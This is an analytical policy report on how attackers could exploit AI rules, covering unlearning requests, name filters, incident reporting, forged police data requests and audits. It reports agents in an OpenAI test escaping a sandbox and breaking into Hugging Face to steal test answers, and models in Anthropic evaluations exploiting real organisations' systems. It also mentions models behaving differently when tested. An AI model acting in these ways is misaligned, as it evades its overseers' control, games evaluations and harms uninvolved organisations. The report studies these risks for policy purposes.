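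The attacks are also harder to carry out against larger models and datasets. The language and reasoning models in the attack experiments had at most eight billion weights, and some of the requests covered several percent of the data used to fine-tune them. For a model trained on a trillion words, 5% would be 50 billion words, which no individual could plausibly claim as personal data. A developer might unlearn a much smaller amount of data without any visible effect. But fine-tuning for safety can use small datasets, where a few dozen examples matter more.

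A developer can also test an unlearned model before releasing it and restore the old weights if something is wrong. It would immediately notice a fall in accuracy from 88% to 4%. Such a test could miss a narrower attack, such as one that adds a hidden trigger, causes a handful of wrong answers or reduces refusals in one area. Jasiorski and colleagues add that a real developer would process hostile requests together with many honest ones, which could strengthen or weaken an attack.

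Developers also have little reason to use unlearning on request while the methods are this unreliable. In 2024, Huang and colleagues considered the immediate risk low because nobody had yet deployed unlearning widely. Since then, no leading developer appears to have announced that it changes the weights of its public models in response to individual requests, and there is no known attack of this kind on a commercial model. The evidence for attacks through forget sets therefore remains experimental. The risk would become more urgent if regulators insisted that developers remove data from the weights themselves.

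### Filters, and the names that ChatGPT would not write

A developer can instead use a filter, but users may notice it. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT would break off an answer with an error when it reached certain names, as CCM's *Why Do Some Names Cause ChatGPT to Crash?* (2024) reported. The best-known example was "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged this name by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write it again.

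Other names on the list belonged to people who had reason to complain about ChatGPT. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after the chatbot falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery. The filter stopped ChatGPT from repeating the claim, but also from saying anything true about him. It also affected everyone else with his name. A teacher, for example, could not have used ChatGPT to process a class list that included a pupil called Brian Hood.

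An attacker who knew a name blocked by such a filter could also put it in a web page or document to stop the chatbot from summarising the rest. To suppress information about a person, an attacker would have to get that person's name added to the filter's list, perhaps by posing as them and complaining about false statements. Both dangers are inferred from how the filter behaved. Nobody has shown that a false request led to any of the blocks.

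Under the earlier cost model, false requests are more likely to target filters than retraining. Adding a name to a filter might cost only a few dollars, so careful review would cost more than it saved. The developer would bear some of the harm from a badly chosen filter, because users would notice the errors and complain, but a block on an uncommon name might go unnoticed for much longer.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of blocked names since 2024, or an explanation of how each name came to be blocked. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many such filters still exist, or whether newer ones are more precise. A filter that made ChatGPT politely change the subject, instead of producing an error as the old one did, would be better for users but much harder to detect.

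## Incident reports

Incident laws require developers to report to the government when an incident occurs, whereas removal and erasure duties start with somebody's request. A hostile party can exploit incident laws by flooding the people who read the reports, by threatening to report a victim, or by obtaining what developers have told officials.

### What developers must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the laws that follow in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) all define a critical safety incident in the same way, as Arnold and Llerena point out. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists four kinds:

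- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

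The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain behaviour by the model, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, so nobody could create a reportable incident just by frightening investors with a false story.

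The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Its definition of a serious incident is broader than the states' and includes serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice must also watch news reports, research papers and incident databases for incidents, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them.

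The table compares the code with the state laws. The California text comes from Counsel Stack, a legal research site, and the New York text comes from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | A serious incident |
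| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Required contents | Date, why the event qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | The same four items | Date, why the event qualifies, short description | Timeline, harm, people affected, chain of events, the model's role, corrective action, root cause |
| Later reports | Optional amendment | Optional amendment | Optional amendment | Updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
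| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General | The EU's AI Office |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt | The EU may share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements |
| Source | Counsel Stack | New York State Senate | Illinois General Assembly | Future of Life Institute; Arnold and Llerena |

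The 24-hour warnings of imminent danger that all three states require go to an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Members of the public can report incidents confidentially through California's portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The law lists four items for a report, and neither the reporter's name nor evidence is among them. The state may fine developers for false or misleading statements (McGuireWoods, 2025), but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets a penalty for a member of the public who invents an incident. General laws against lying to officials might still apply.

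Officials in all three states must review developers' reports but may leave the public's unread.

### Flooding the people who read reports

No one appears to have flooded an AI incident channel yet. The closest well-documented comparison is curl, a free program that many devices use to transfer data over the internet. A small team led by Daniel Stenberg has to decide whether each reported security flaw is real.

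At first the problem was false reports written with AI. Stenberg tried to discourage them with a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN, a news site about free software. Bans and public shaming did not stop the false reports either. In January 2026 curl stopped paying for valid reports.

Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that false reports have practically disappeared since spring, but he considers the accurate ones that replaced them a much harder problem. By May they were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day, according to his account quoted in Willison's *The pressure* (2026), and each was long and detailed. The curl team then refused all reports in July except those from customers with paid support contracts, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of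 bliss*.

Reports kept arriving in large numbers after the break. About ten a day came in over an October weekend and the days that followed, and Stenberg spent most of a week on them, according to his newsletter of October 24, 2026. The team then had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities to deal with, and it decided to handle all but the most serious reports in public so that more people could help. Stenberg (2026) acknowledged in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this would give attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws. On November 5, a single automated email brought 45 more claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of them rated low in severity. It came from an Anthropic scanning service that curl had asked to join (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026).

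Most of these people were trying to help, and their reports still pushed an experienced team to its limit. Checking whether reports are true would therefore not be enough to protect an AI developer from a flood of them, because an attacker could send reports that are accurate but trivial. Stenberg describes AI tools that find flaws in combinations of curl's options that nobody is likely to use. Similarly, someone could generate thousands of contrived conversations in which a model really deceives the user. Almost none would meet the legal definition of an incident, but someone would have to read them to check.

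An attacker could hide a genuine warning by flooding a state office with public reports. Reading 1,000 reports at 15 minutes each would take one official more than six weeks of work. The office could leave public reports unread, but it would then miss any genuine warnings among them. Wei and Heim (2026) argue in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that knowledge of AI incidents may be spread among many people, and that public reports to regulators have made products safer in other industries.

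Someone could also pose as a developer to make sure that officials read a false report. Officials in New York can easily check who sent a report, because large developers must give the state three contacts whom they can call.

A developer would find a flood of reports harder to ignore. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour clock starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and a stranger's message could contain that information. The laws do not specify whether a developer has "learned" something in a message that nobody has opened, so a cautious company would read every message. A company that signed the EU code could not close its intake channel for a month as curl did, because the code requires it to accept outside reports.

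Reports about models can also take longer to check than reports about software. Many of the reports curl receives now include code that the team can run to trigger the flaw, but a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. The developer can look for the alleged conversation in its logs, but it has no logs if the reporter ran a downloadable model on their own computer.

Leading developers have far more staff than the curl project, and they can use their own models to group duplicate reports and discard obvious nonsense. That would probably defeat a crude flood of reports. Such filtering would be less useful for deciding whether a deceptive answer shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, a judgment that would fall to the same specialists who respond to real incidents. Someone who had caused a real incident could send a flood of reports at the same time to slow those specialists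 down.

### The hackers who reported their victim

In November 2023 the ransomware group ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, said it had stolen data from MeridianLink, a California company that makes lending software. The group demanded a ransom and threatened to publish the data. It also filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US public companies, saying that MeridianLink had not disclosed the breach. This appears to be the first time a ransomware group reported its own victim to the SEC, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Group Files SEC Complaint Over Victim’s Failure to Disclose Data Breach* (2023).

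The complaint accused MeridianLink of missing a four-day deadline in the SEC's new disclosure rules. But the deadline did not apply until 18 December, as the law firm Debevoise noted in *Hackers Turned Whistleblowers* (2023). Even if it had applied, the four business days would have started only when MeridianLink decided that the breach was material, or important to investors. The company was still investigating and had apparently not yet decided.

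ALPHV also said the attack took place on 7 November, while MeridianLink said it was on Friday 10 November. By MeridianLink's date, the four business days would have ended on 16 November even if counted from the attack. ALPHV published screenshots of its complaint the day before, on 15 November.

Debevoise explains the complaint as a way to pressure the victim. Fewer companies were paying ransoms, and an SEC investigation can be expensive and embarrassing whatever it finds. ALPHV was probably not seeking a whistleblower reward, since the SEC pays these only to individuals who identify themselves. The SEC declined to comment.

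Someone who stole an AI model's weights could threaten the developer in the same way. But under the state laws, the theft is a critical safety incident only if it leads to injury or death, so after most thefts the developer would have broken no reporting duty. Even when the duty applies, a large developer would usually have much more to fear from the release of its weights than from a fine. The blackmailer would also have to publicize the incident themselves, because the state keeps incident reports out of its public records.

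Unlike ALPHV, an extortionist targeting an AI developer could start the reporting deadline. The SEC's deadline starts only once the company judges the breach material, but in New York and Illinois, a ransom note with convincing evidence could give the developer enough information to start the 72 hours. The extortionist would then know roughly when the deadline expired and could time further demands to match.

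The developer's best response is to report the incident quickly, because a threat to tell the state has no force once the state knows. A first report needs only a few sentences, and the developer can amend it later. Debevoise gave public companies more cautious advice, warning that disclosing more readily under such threats would set a dangerous precedent. But that advice concerned SEC disclosures, which are public and can move a company's share price. A confidential report to a state office harms the developer much less.

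Lawmakers could weaken the threat further by sending some reports to a body that cannot punish anyone. In American aviation, NASA receives voluntary safety reports on behalf of the regulator and can guarantee anonymity. Wei and Heim consider this the best model for voluntary reporting. They add that few systems work well both for learning from accidents and for holding companies responsible, so a state that wanted both might need two systems.

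### What the reports reveal

An incident report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet, which makes the report useful to an attacker. The government that demands it may also use it for attacks.

Since September 2021, China has required companies that do business there to report software vulnerabilities to its industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering them. Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced the path of these reports in *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council. The ministry must share them with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national team that responds to computer attacks. CNCERT/CC's partners, who can then see the reports, include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and a military contractor connected to the hacking of Anthem, an American health insurer. Because the rules also restrict publication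 until a fix is available, these bodies can learn about a flaw while attackers can still exploit it.

In late 2021 a researcher at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and privately told the people who maintain it. China's industry ministry then suspended Alibaba's cloud business from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because it had not promptly told the ministry as well, according to the Atlantic Council.

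The evidence that Chinese intelligence can see the reports is stronger than the evidence that it has used them. In 2022 Microsoft found that hacking groups based in China were using more previously unknown flaws, and called the reporting rule a "likely" cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. They also describe a separate database run by the Ministry of State Security, to which 151 security companies supply at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year. That volume shows how much the ministry wants such information, but the companies supply it through partnerships, not under the 48-hour rule. Nobody has publicly traced a particular attack to a particular mandatory report.

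The rule could affect companies outside China that run models released by Chinese developers. If one of these developers found a flaw in the software that runs its model, Chinese intelligence could learn of it before those companies did.

Hackers can steal reports even from a government that wants them only for safety. Between 23 and 26 January 2024, a hacker broke into an online tool that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used to collect security information from chemical plants. The hacker might have seen plants' assessments of their own vulnerabilities, their security plans, and information submitted for vetting staff. In a letter to those affected, CISA (2024) said it had found no evidence that anyone had copied the data out.

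A thief would learn little from a state incident report of four short items. Large developers must also send the states summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Those summaries could reveal what unreleased models can do and how the models might evade controls. All three laws restrict which officials can see this material, but they still create several places to steal it from. A single incident report would go to one office each in California and New York and two in Illinois, and each state may pass it on to other parts of government.

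Reports under the EU code would be more valuable to a thief because they explain the chain of events and the root cause. Arnold and Llerena want American reports to contain more detail too, including how a developer secured its test environment and whether the harm is continuing. They also call for firm confidentiality rules, but these would restrain officials and not hackers. It would help more if, as they also suggest, the developer could send a simple notice first and a full report after resolving the incident, when the details would be less useful to an attacker.

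### Europe's rules for delaying circulation

The EU has tried to deal with this danger in the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to use a shared online system to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the system and describes it in *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. An AI developer that sells a desktop or phone app in the EU probably has to use the system.

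A manufacturer files one report, and the system sends it to a national cybersecurity team. That team normally passes it on immediately to its counterparts in other member states where the product is available. This warns more defenders but also gives more people details of a working attack.

Article 16 of the Act therefore lets the first team delay circulation for as long as strictly necessary, if it has justified security reasons. Even ENISA receives only an outline of the report at first if the manufacturer states that one of three "particularly exceptional circumstances" applies:

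- Attackers have exploited the vulnerability only in the member state that received the report, as far as anyone knows.
- Circulating the details would harm that state's essential interests.
- Circulation would itself create an imminent and high security risk.

From the outline, ENISA learns that the manufacturer has made a report and gets only general information about the product and the attack. ENISA therefore knows whom to ask for the rest, but someone who stole its copy would not find instructions for an attack.

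While one country holds back a report under these rules, defenders elsewhere may not know that attackers are exploiting a product they use. To avoid embarrassment, a manufacturer might also exaggerate the danger of sharing the report. The American AI laws have no comparable system of staged release. They direct officials to consider security before passing a report on, although New York leaves this to the office's discretion.

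### Child abuse material and innocent users

AI developers report child abuse material far more often than safety incidents. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they know about it. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, covering 126,226 pieces of content, according to its *Trust & transparency* page.

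Someone with access to another person's account could, in principle, plant illegal material there and cause the developer to report the account's innocent owner. The developer would see only that the account contained the material, so its report would describe the material accurately but could lead investigators to the wrong person. The victim might also lose the account. OpenAI's reports average about one piece of content each, so a report based on a single planted file might not look unusual.

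There is no known case of this through an AI developer's reports, and OpenAI does not publish how many of its reports turned out to be mistaken or malicious. The attacker would have to obtain and send illegal material, which is a serious crime and should deter most people who want to harass somebody. Login times, network addresses and device records could help show that someone else had used the account. A developer can reduce the danger by preserving those records and including them with its report.

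Developers still have good reason to report quickly, because the material may show a child who is being abused now. They can't wait until they have proved who uploaded it, and they are poorly equipped to investigate that. But they should not treat a report as proof of guilt, and a banned user needs a way to tell a person at the company that somebody else had access to the account.

### How wide should the definition be?

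A narrow definition of an incident can miss events like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could break into computer systems. It had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and put the agents in a sandbox, a test environment without internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. They ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that OpenAI had not released.

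The law arguably did not require OpenAI to report this, according to Arnold and Llerena. California's law was the only one of the three in force, but the definition in the others would have given the same result. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, so the incident could qualify only as a case of a model deceiving its developer. That category has several conditions, all of which must apply:

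- **Deception of the developer.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every available method without trying to hide it.
- **Outside a test designed to provoke the deception.** The attack happened during a test, but the test was meant to measure hacking skill. OpenAI did not design it to make the agents attack a real company. This condition was probably met.
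- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet. The harm was limited, and most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions to some extent.

OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily, but another company might have stayed silent.

A narrow definition makes false reports easier to dismiss. A real death, injury or billion-dollar loss should leave traces in hospital records, police files or the news, so an invented one can be checked. A claim that a model deceived its developer falls in the only category that does not require harm, and it is easier to invent because often only the developer has the records to disprove it. The phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" is also open to dispute.

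Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events likely to change what the government or the public knows about the risks. These would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced abilities in dangerous fields, and failures of safety or security. The theft of a model's weights would count even if nobody was hurt. Wei and Heim also count near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly qualify under either approach.

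A wider definition would help attackers in some ways. More false reports would sound plausible, and someone who stole a model's weights could threaten to report the developer, truthfully, for not disclosing the theft. Governments would also hold more information worth stealing.

Lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by widening the duty for developers while leaving officials free to ignore weak reports from the public. But developers should not be allowed to ignore outsiders altogether. Hugging Face, the victim, announced the attack five days before OpenAI said its agents were responsible. A developer should have to consider a credible warning from a named organisation, even if it may discard an anonymous message with no evidence.

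Arnold and Llerena also suggest that developers send a brief notice for most incidents and a full account only for serious ones that meet a narrower definition. This would limit both the extra work and what a thief could learn. With these limits, a wider definition seems worth the risk, because the attack on Hugging Face may have fallen outside the law, while false incident reports against AI developers are still hypothetical.

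Better evidence may take time, because California's first annual summary of incidents isn't due until 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* page listed the deadlines but no filed summary. The summary will cover only incidents that officials have reviewed, so it may not show how many false reports from the public went unread.

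## Forged official demands and audits

A developer can look up the government office to which it sends incident reports. When it receives a police request for user data, however, it has to work out whether the sender is really a police officer. Auditors are easier to identify but may see far more than any police officer asks for.

### Subpoenas, warrants and emergencies

American investigators normally need legal papers to get data from a company. A subpoena can oblige an AI developer to hand over "non-content" data, such as a user's name, email address and payment details. Police need a search warrant for content, meaning what the user typed or uploaded and what the model answered. OpenAI (2026) applies these rules in its policy on government requests. Police must name the officer responsible, identify the account, and specify the records they want and the period covered. Police outside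 the US often have to go through a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which their own government asks the American authorities to obtain the data.

An emergency data request needs no subpoena or warrant. Under OpenAI's policy, the officer has to describe the emergency, explain why there is no time for legal process, and explain how the data would prevent death or serious injury. OpenAI then decides whether to disclose anything. The policy refers to "user data" in general, so a convincing emergency request could obtain conversations that would otherwise require a warrant.

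A suspicious reader can look up the court and case named in a forged warrant, but an emergency request contains little besides the sender's own story. Claiming an emergency can also keep the company from notifying the user, who is best placed to spot a lie. OpenAI normally tells users about a government demand before it discloses their data, but it may not do so when a warning could put someone in danger, and Anthropic makes a similar exception. If a stalker invents an emergency about a woman, she might learn of the request only after he has her address.

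The sender also puts moral pressure on whoever reads the request. Krebs on Security (2022), a news site about computer crime, described hackers who claimed that innocent people would suffer or die unless the company answered immediately. Federal law sets no penalty for refusing, so F in the earlier cost model represents the chance that someone the company could have helped save will die, rather than a fine.

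Even a careful recipient of an official demand has no list to check the officer's name against. The US has about 18,000 police agencies, and Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor, told Krebs on Security that there is no validated list of the people entitled to make such demands. To send a forged demand, a hacker needs access to only one poorly protected police email account.

### What companies confirmed and what hackers claimed

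Discord, a chat platform, confirmed in 2022 that it had complied with a forged request. The sender wanted the internet address history of accounts linked to the phone number of an 18-year-old in Indiana. Discord had checked that the request came from a genuine police account, but a hacker had taken over that account.

The evidence about Apple and Meta is weaker. Three people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that in mid-2021 both companies gave hackers basic customer details such as home addresses and phone numbers, according to the South China Morning Post's *Apple, Meta gave customer data to hackers posing as law enforcement officials*. Apple responded by pointing to its guidelines. Meta said it had worked with law enforcement on suspected fraudulent requests "in this case", without saying whether it had disclosed anything. Snap received a forged request from the same hackers, but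 whether it complied is unclear.

Apple provided data for 93% of the 1,162 emergency requests it received in the second half of 2020, and Meta for 77% of the 21,700 it received in the first half of 2021. These figures suggest that a forged request that looked genuine had a good chance of success, though they do not show how many requests were forged.

Hackers have sold forged demands as a service. In April 2021 a British teenager offered them on a crime forum for $100 to $250 each, according to Krebs on Security. The FBI warned companies in *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) that such offers had become more common. One seller advertised government email accounts and real stolen subpoenas to copy. Another claimed to control government emails from more than 25 countries. These details come from the sellers' advertisements, and sellers have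 an obvious reason to exaggerate.

The FBI also said that PayPal refused a hacker's forged treaty request, which was about a child-trafficking investigation and included a case number and a legal code. The FBI notes that criminals use the term "emergency data request" loosely for forged subpoenas and treaty requests too, so some of their boasts may not concern emergencies.

In 2025, hackers deceived Charter Communications by impersonating the sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, without needing to break into a police account. They registered the domain jaxsheriff.us, which resembles the office's real domain, jaxsheriff.org. They also faked the office's phone number and used the names and badge numbers of real officers, according to TechSpot. Wired reviewed information about the deception, and a spokesperson for the sheriff's office called the impersonation "definitely concerning". Charter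 declined to comment.

Most other information about this group comes from a member who calls himself Exempt. He claimed that the group had sent up to 500 forged requests, made over $18,000 in August, and tricked Apple, Amazon and the video platform Rumble. Amazon said it had blocked an impersonator after noticing irregularities. Exempt gave Wired evidence that Apple had supplied a customer's home address and phone number, and Apple did not respond to Wired's questions.

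A warrant requirement does not help if nobody checks the warrant carefully. According to EFF, Verizon gave a stalker his victim's address and phone logs after he sent it a fake warrant. The warrant lacked a form that his state requires and named an officer who did not exist in the department. He sent it from Proton Mail, which anyone can use. Checking any of these details might have exposed him.

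Fear of arrest may limit the number of forgeries. Nicholas Weaver, a security specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Krebs on Security that most criminal hackers considered fake emergency requests too risky. He also called the problem "fundamentally unfixable" without a national change in how people prove their identity online.

### What AI developers receive

Apple, Meta and Amazon also develop AI, but these forgeries sought details of ordinary customer accounts, so they count as evidence from outside AI development. But AI developers are becoming more attractive targets because police now ask them for data much more often. The table shows how many government requests OpenAI and Anthropic received, with the number that led to disclosure in brackets. OpenAI's summary for 2026 gives only the number received.

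| Developer and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2024 | 1 (0) | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

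Non-content requests to OpenAI rose almost elevenfold in 18 months. Anthropic's numbers were much smaller, but in September 2026 the latest report on its website covered only the period to December 2025. The table leaves out US national security demands, which companies may report only in broad ranges (OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for late 2025). The table also leaves out demands from private lawsuits, which OpenAI handles through a separate procedure. Someone who wants a critic's data could file a lawsuit and subpoena OpenAI, although OpenAI promises to notify the user first where it can.

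OpenAI disclosed data for only one of the ten emergency requests it received in late 2025, a far lower share than Apple or Meta reported for 2020 and 2021. Ten requests are too few to prove that OpenAI is stricter. Some may have concerned accounts that did not exist, and police may have returned with a warrant. OpenAI also has more time for each request. It received about one emergency request a week in the first half of 2026, while Meta received 120 a day in 2021. If the number kept nearly tripling every six months, OpenAI would receive about 1,700 in the first half of 2028, or more than nine a day. Staff could still read each one, but they would have to work around the clock.

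Neither company publishes a separate count of forged requests. A successful forgery would appear in the table as a disclosure, and a failed one as an ordinary refusal. Outsiders therefore cannot use these figures to tell whether forgers have targeted AI developers or how often they succeeded.

A successful forger could obtain a user's conversations as well as their address. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers, and a stalker or blackmailer could use this information. A safety tester's account would show which attacks on a model the tester had tried and which had worked. An employee of an AI company who had used a rival's chatbot to draft a complaint to a regulator could lose their anonymity. These dangers are inferred from the kind of data developers hold.

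OpenAI requires police to submit data requests through Kodex, a portal that vets its users, although Exempt claims that his group used hijacked police accounts there before Kodex locked it out. For content removal, OpenAI instead asks governments to send demands in writing from an official government email address, which is what the sellers in the FBI's warning were offering. OpenAI also assesses the legal basis of each demand and its effect on users' human rights, so a hijacked address alone would not be enough to get material removed.

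A forged request to preserve data could also help an attacker, even though it reveals no data. OpenAI will keep a user's data for 90 days if police ask, and for another 90 if they extend the request. A stalker could use this to keep a victim's conversations from being deleted while preparing a better forgery. Anthropic received seven preservation requests in late 2025, covering 29 accounts.

The law allows developers to refuse every emergency request, but some of the emergencies are real. A user may have described a plan to kill somebody, or may be about to commit suicide. Allison Nixon of the security company Unit 221B told Bloomberg that employees had often "quietly saved lives" because the law let them respond quickly. She added that whenever a company had been deceived, a person at the centre of it was trying to do the right thing.

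### What auditors may see

The Illinois audit and the European Union's power to evaluate models both give outsiders access to a developer's secrets. From 2028, the Illinois auditor will check each year whether the developer has followed the law's safety rules, including its own published safety framework. That framework must explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, protects unreleased weights from theft, and manages the dangers of using its models internally.

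The European Commission can demand documents and other information from the developer of a general-purpose model, according to its *Article 91* page on the AI Act. If that is not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, the AI Office can test the model. It can also do so to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission's *Article 92* page describes this testing power, which extends to source code.

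The European Commission then set out detailed rules in July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. They have been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The table compares them with the Illinois General Assembly's rules.

| | Illinois audit | EU evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner | The developer | The Commission |
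| What the examiner may see | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents | Whatever suits the aims of the evaluation, up to everything the developer's employees can access; this may include weights, source code and the computers that run the model |
| What the developer may restrict | Note-taking, copying and removal of materials; it may also insist on review at its own premises | Nothing that would "materially impede" a proper evaluation |
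| Ties to other companies | Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other | The Commission considers shared ownership, staff and resources, and contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months |
| Records of the examiner's activity | No specific rule | The Commission may have the developer switch off logging of its access, as far as necessary |

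An Illinois auditor might never have access to a model's weights, but a thief would still benefit from reading the documents on how the developer protects them, which could show what protections exist and where the auditor found them lacking. An EU examiner could have direct access to the weights and could also change the model's internal state while it runs.

### How an audit could go wrong

An impostor would find an audit harder to exploit than an emergency request. In Illinois, the impostor would have to pose as someone from the audit firm the developer has already hired and ask, for example, for a document that had supposedly gone missing. The audit report might help the impostor, because it must list everyone who took part. The developer must publish a copy of the report but may redact names if its security requires it.

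Someone could also pose as the Commission. Documents that the Commission sends digitally must carry a qualified electronic signature, which EU law ties to a verified identity. A developer can reject a digital demand that lacks one, but usually can't check a police officer's email this way.

A hacker who cannot impersonate an auditor could break into a real auditor's systems instead. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that few firms will qualify for the Illinois audits at first. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and AI researchers may lack auditing experience or the necessary independence. If three or four firms audit all the large developers, breaking into one firm could expose several developers.

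An accident in 2026 gave some idea of how an error at one outside firm can spread. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested its models' hacking skills with the evaluation company Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the access on. Three models reached the systems of three real organisations, mistook them for part of the exercise, and exploited weaknesses such as poor passwords. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen data, and took full responsibility.

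*Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic had identified four such evaluations, all built by the same partner. Incidents at OpenAI and Meta reportedly involved the same testing company, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026). In Anthropic's case, nobody attacked the evaluator or stole a model. But an attacker who controlled a shared evaluator could have deliberately left the internet connection on in evaluations for more than one developer.

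An auditor, or a hacker using an auditor's account, could also copy material. Weights are hard to copy unnoticed because the files are so large. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which would take about 28 hours to send over a connection limited to ten megabytes a second. A developer monitoring its outgoing traffic ought to notice. Text is much easier to take. An auditor can memorize the score at which a misuse filter blocks a message, so even a ban on notes would not keep it secret.

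The unredacted audit report would also be worth stealing. Illinois requires it to describe any material failures to follow the law and to assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer must keep the report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. Copies held by the state are exempt from public-records requests, but a hacker might still steal them.

A hostile party could also try to influence the auditor's findings. Illinois forbids a developer to make the auditor's payment depend on the audit's result, but its audit provisions do not mention an auditor's ties to rival developers. An auditor that earned most of its income from one AI company could legally audit that company's competitor, and might be tempted to write a harsher report. The EU considers ties to other developers and lets the developer under evaluation object to an expert who is not independent.

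Bias in the developer's favour seems more likely in Illinois. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and decides whether to rehire them the next year. The law does not require the developer to change auditors, so an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient. A lenient report would harm safety more than a hostile one, because the developer can publicly dispute unfair criticism but nobody inside the company has much reason to challenge undeserved praise.

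Finally, audits take staff away from safety work, because the people who can explain a developer's risk assessments are largely the people who write them. An annual audit is predictable, and Latham & Watkins advises developers to prepare their documents and security rules well in advance. In the EU, the Commission can send a request at any time and set the deadline, although the developer can ask for an extension and the AI Office may discuss its concerns informally first.

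Outsiders cannot order an EU evaluation, but they may help to provoke one. A company that builds products on another developer's model can complain to the EU about that developer, and the Commission can open proceedings in response. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market while it investigates, if it makes an initial finding that the developer broke the law. A rival might therefore file a convincing but false complaint to try to delay a release. It would have to persuade the Commission that there was a risk of serious damage, which is much harder than filling in a takedown form. This route is inferred from the rules, which are only a few months old.

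### The case against shallow access

A developer could use these dangers as an excuse to show auditors very little, which would make the audit almost worthless. An auditor who can only send questions to a model cannot be sure it is the version that customers or employees use. The model might also behave well because it detects that it is being tested, and examining its internal activity could help reveal this. An auditor who reads only documents the developer selected will mostly get the developer's preferred account of itself.

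The EU rules reflect this objection by prohibiting technical or other constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. The power to switch off logging has a similar purpose. A developer that could watch every test might train its next model to pass them.

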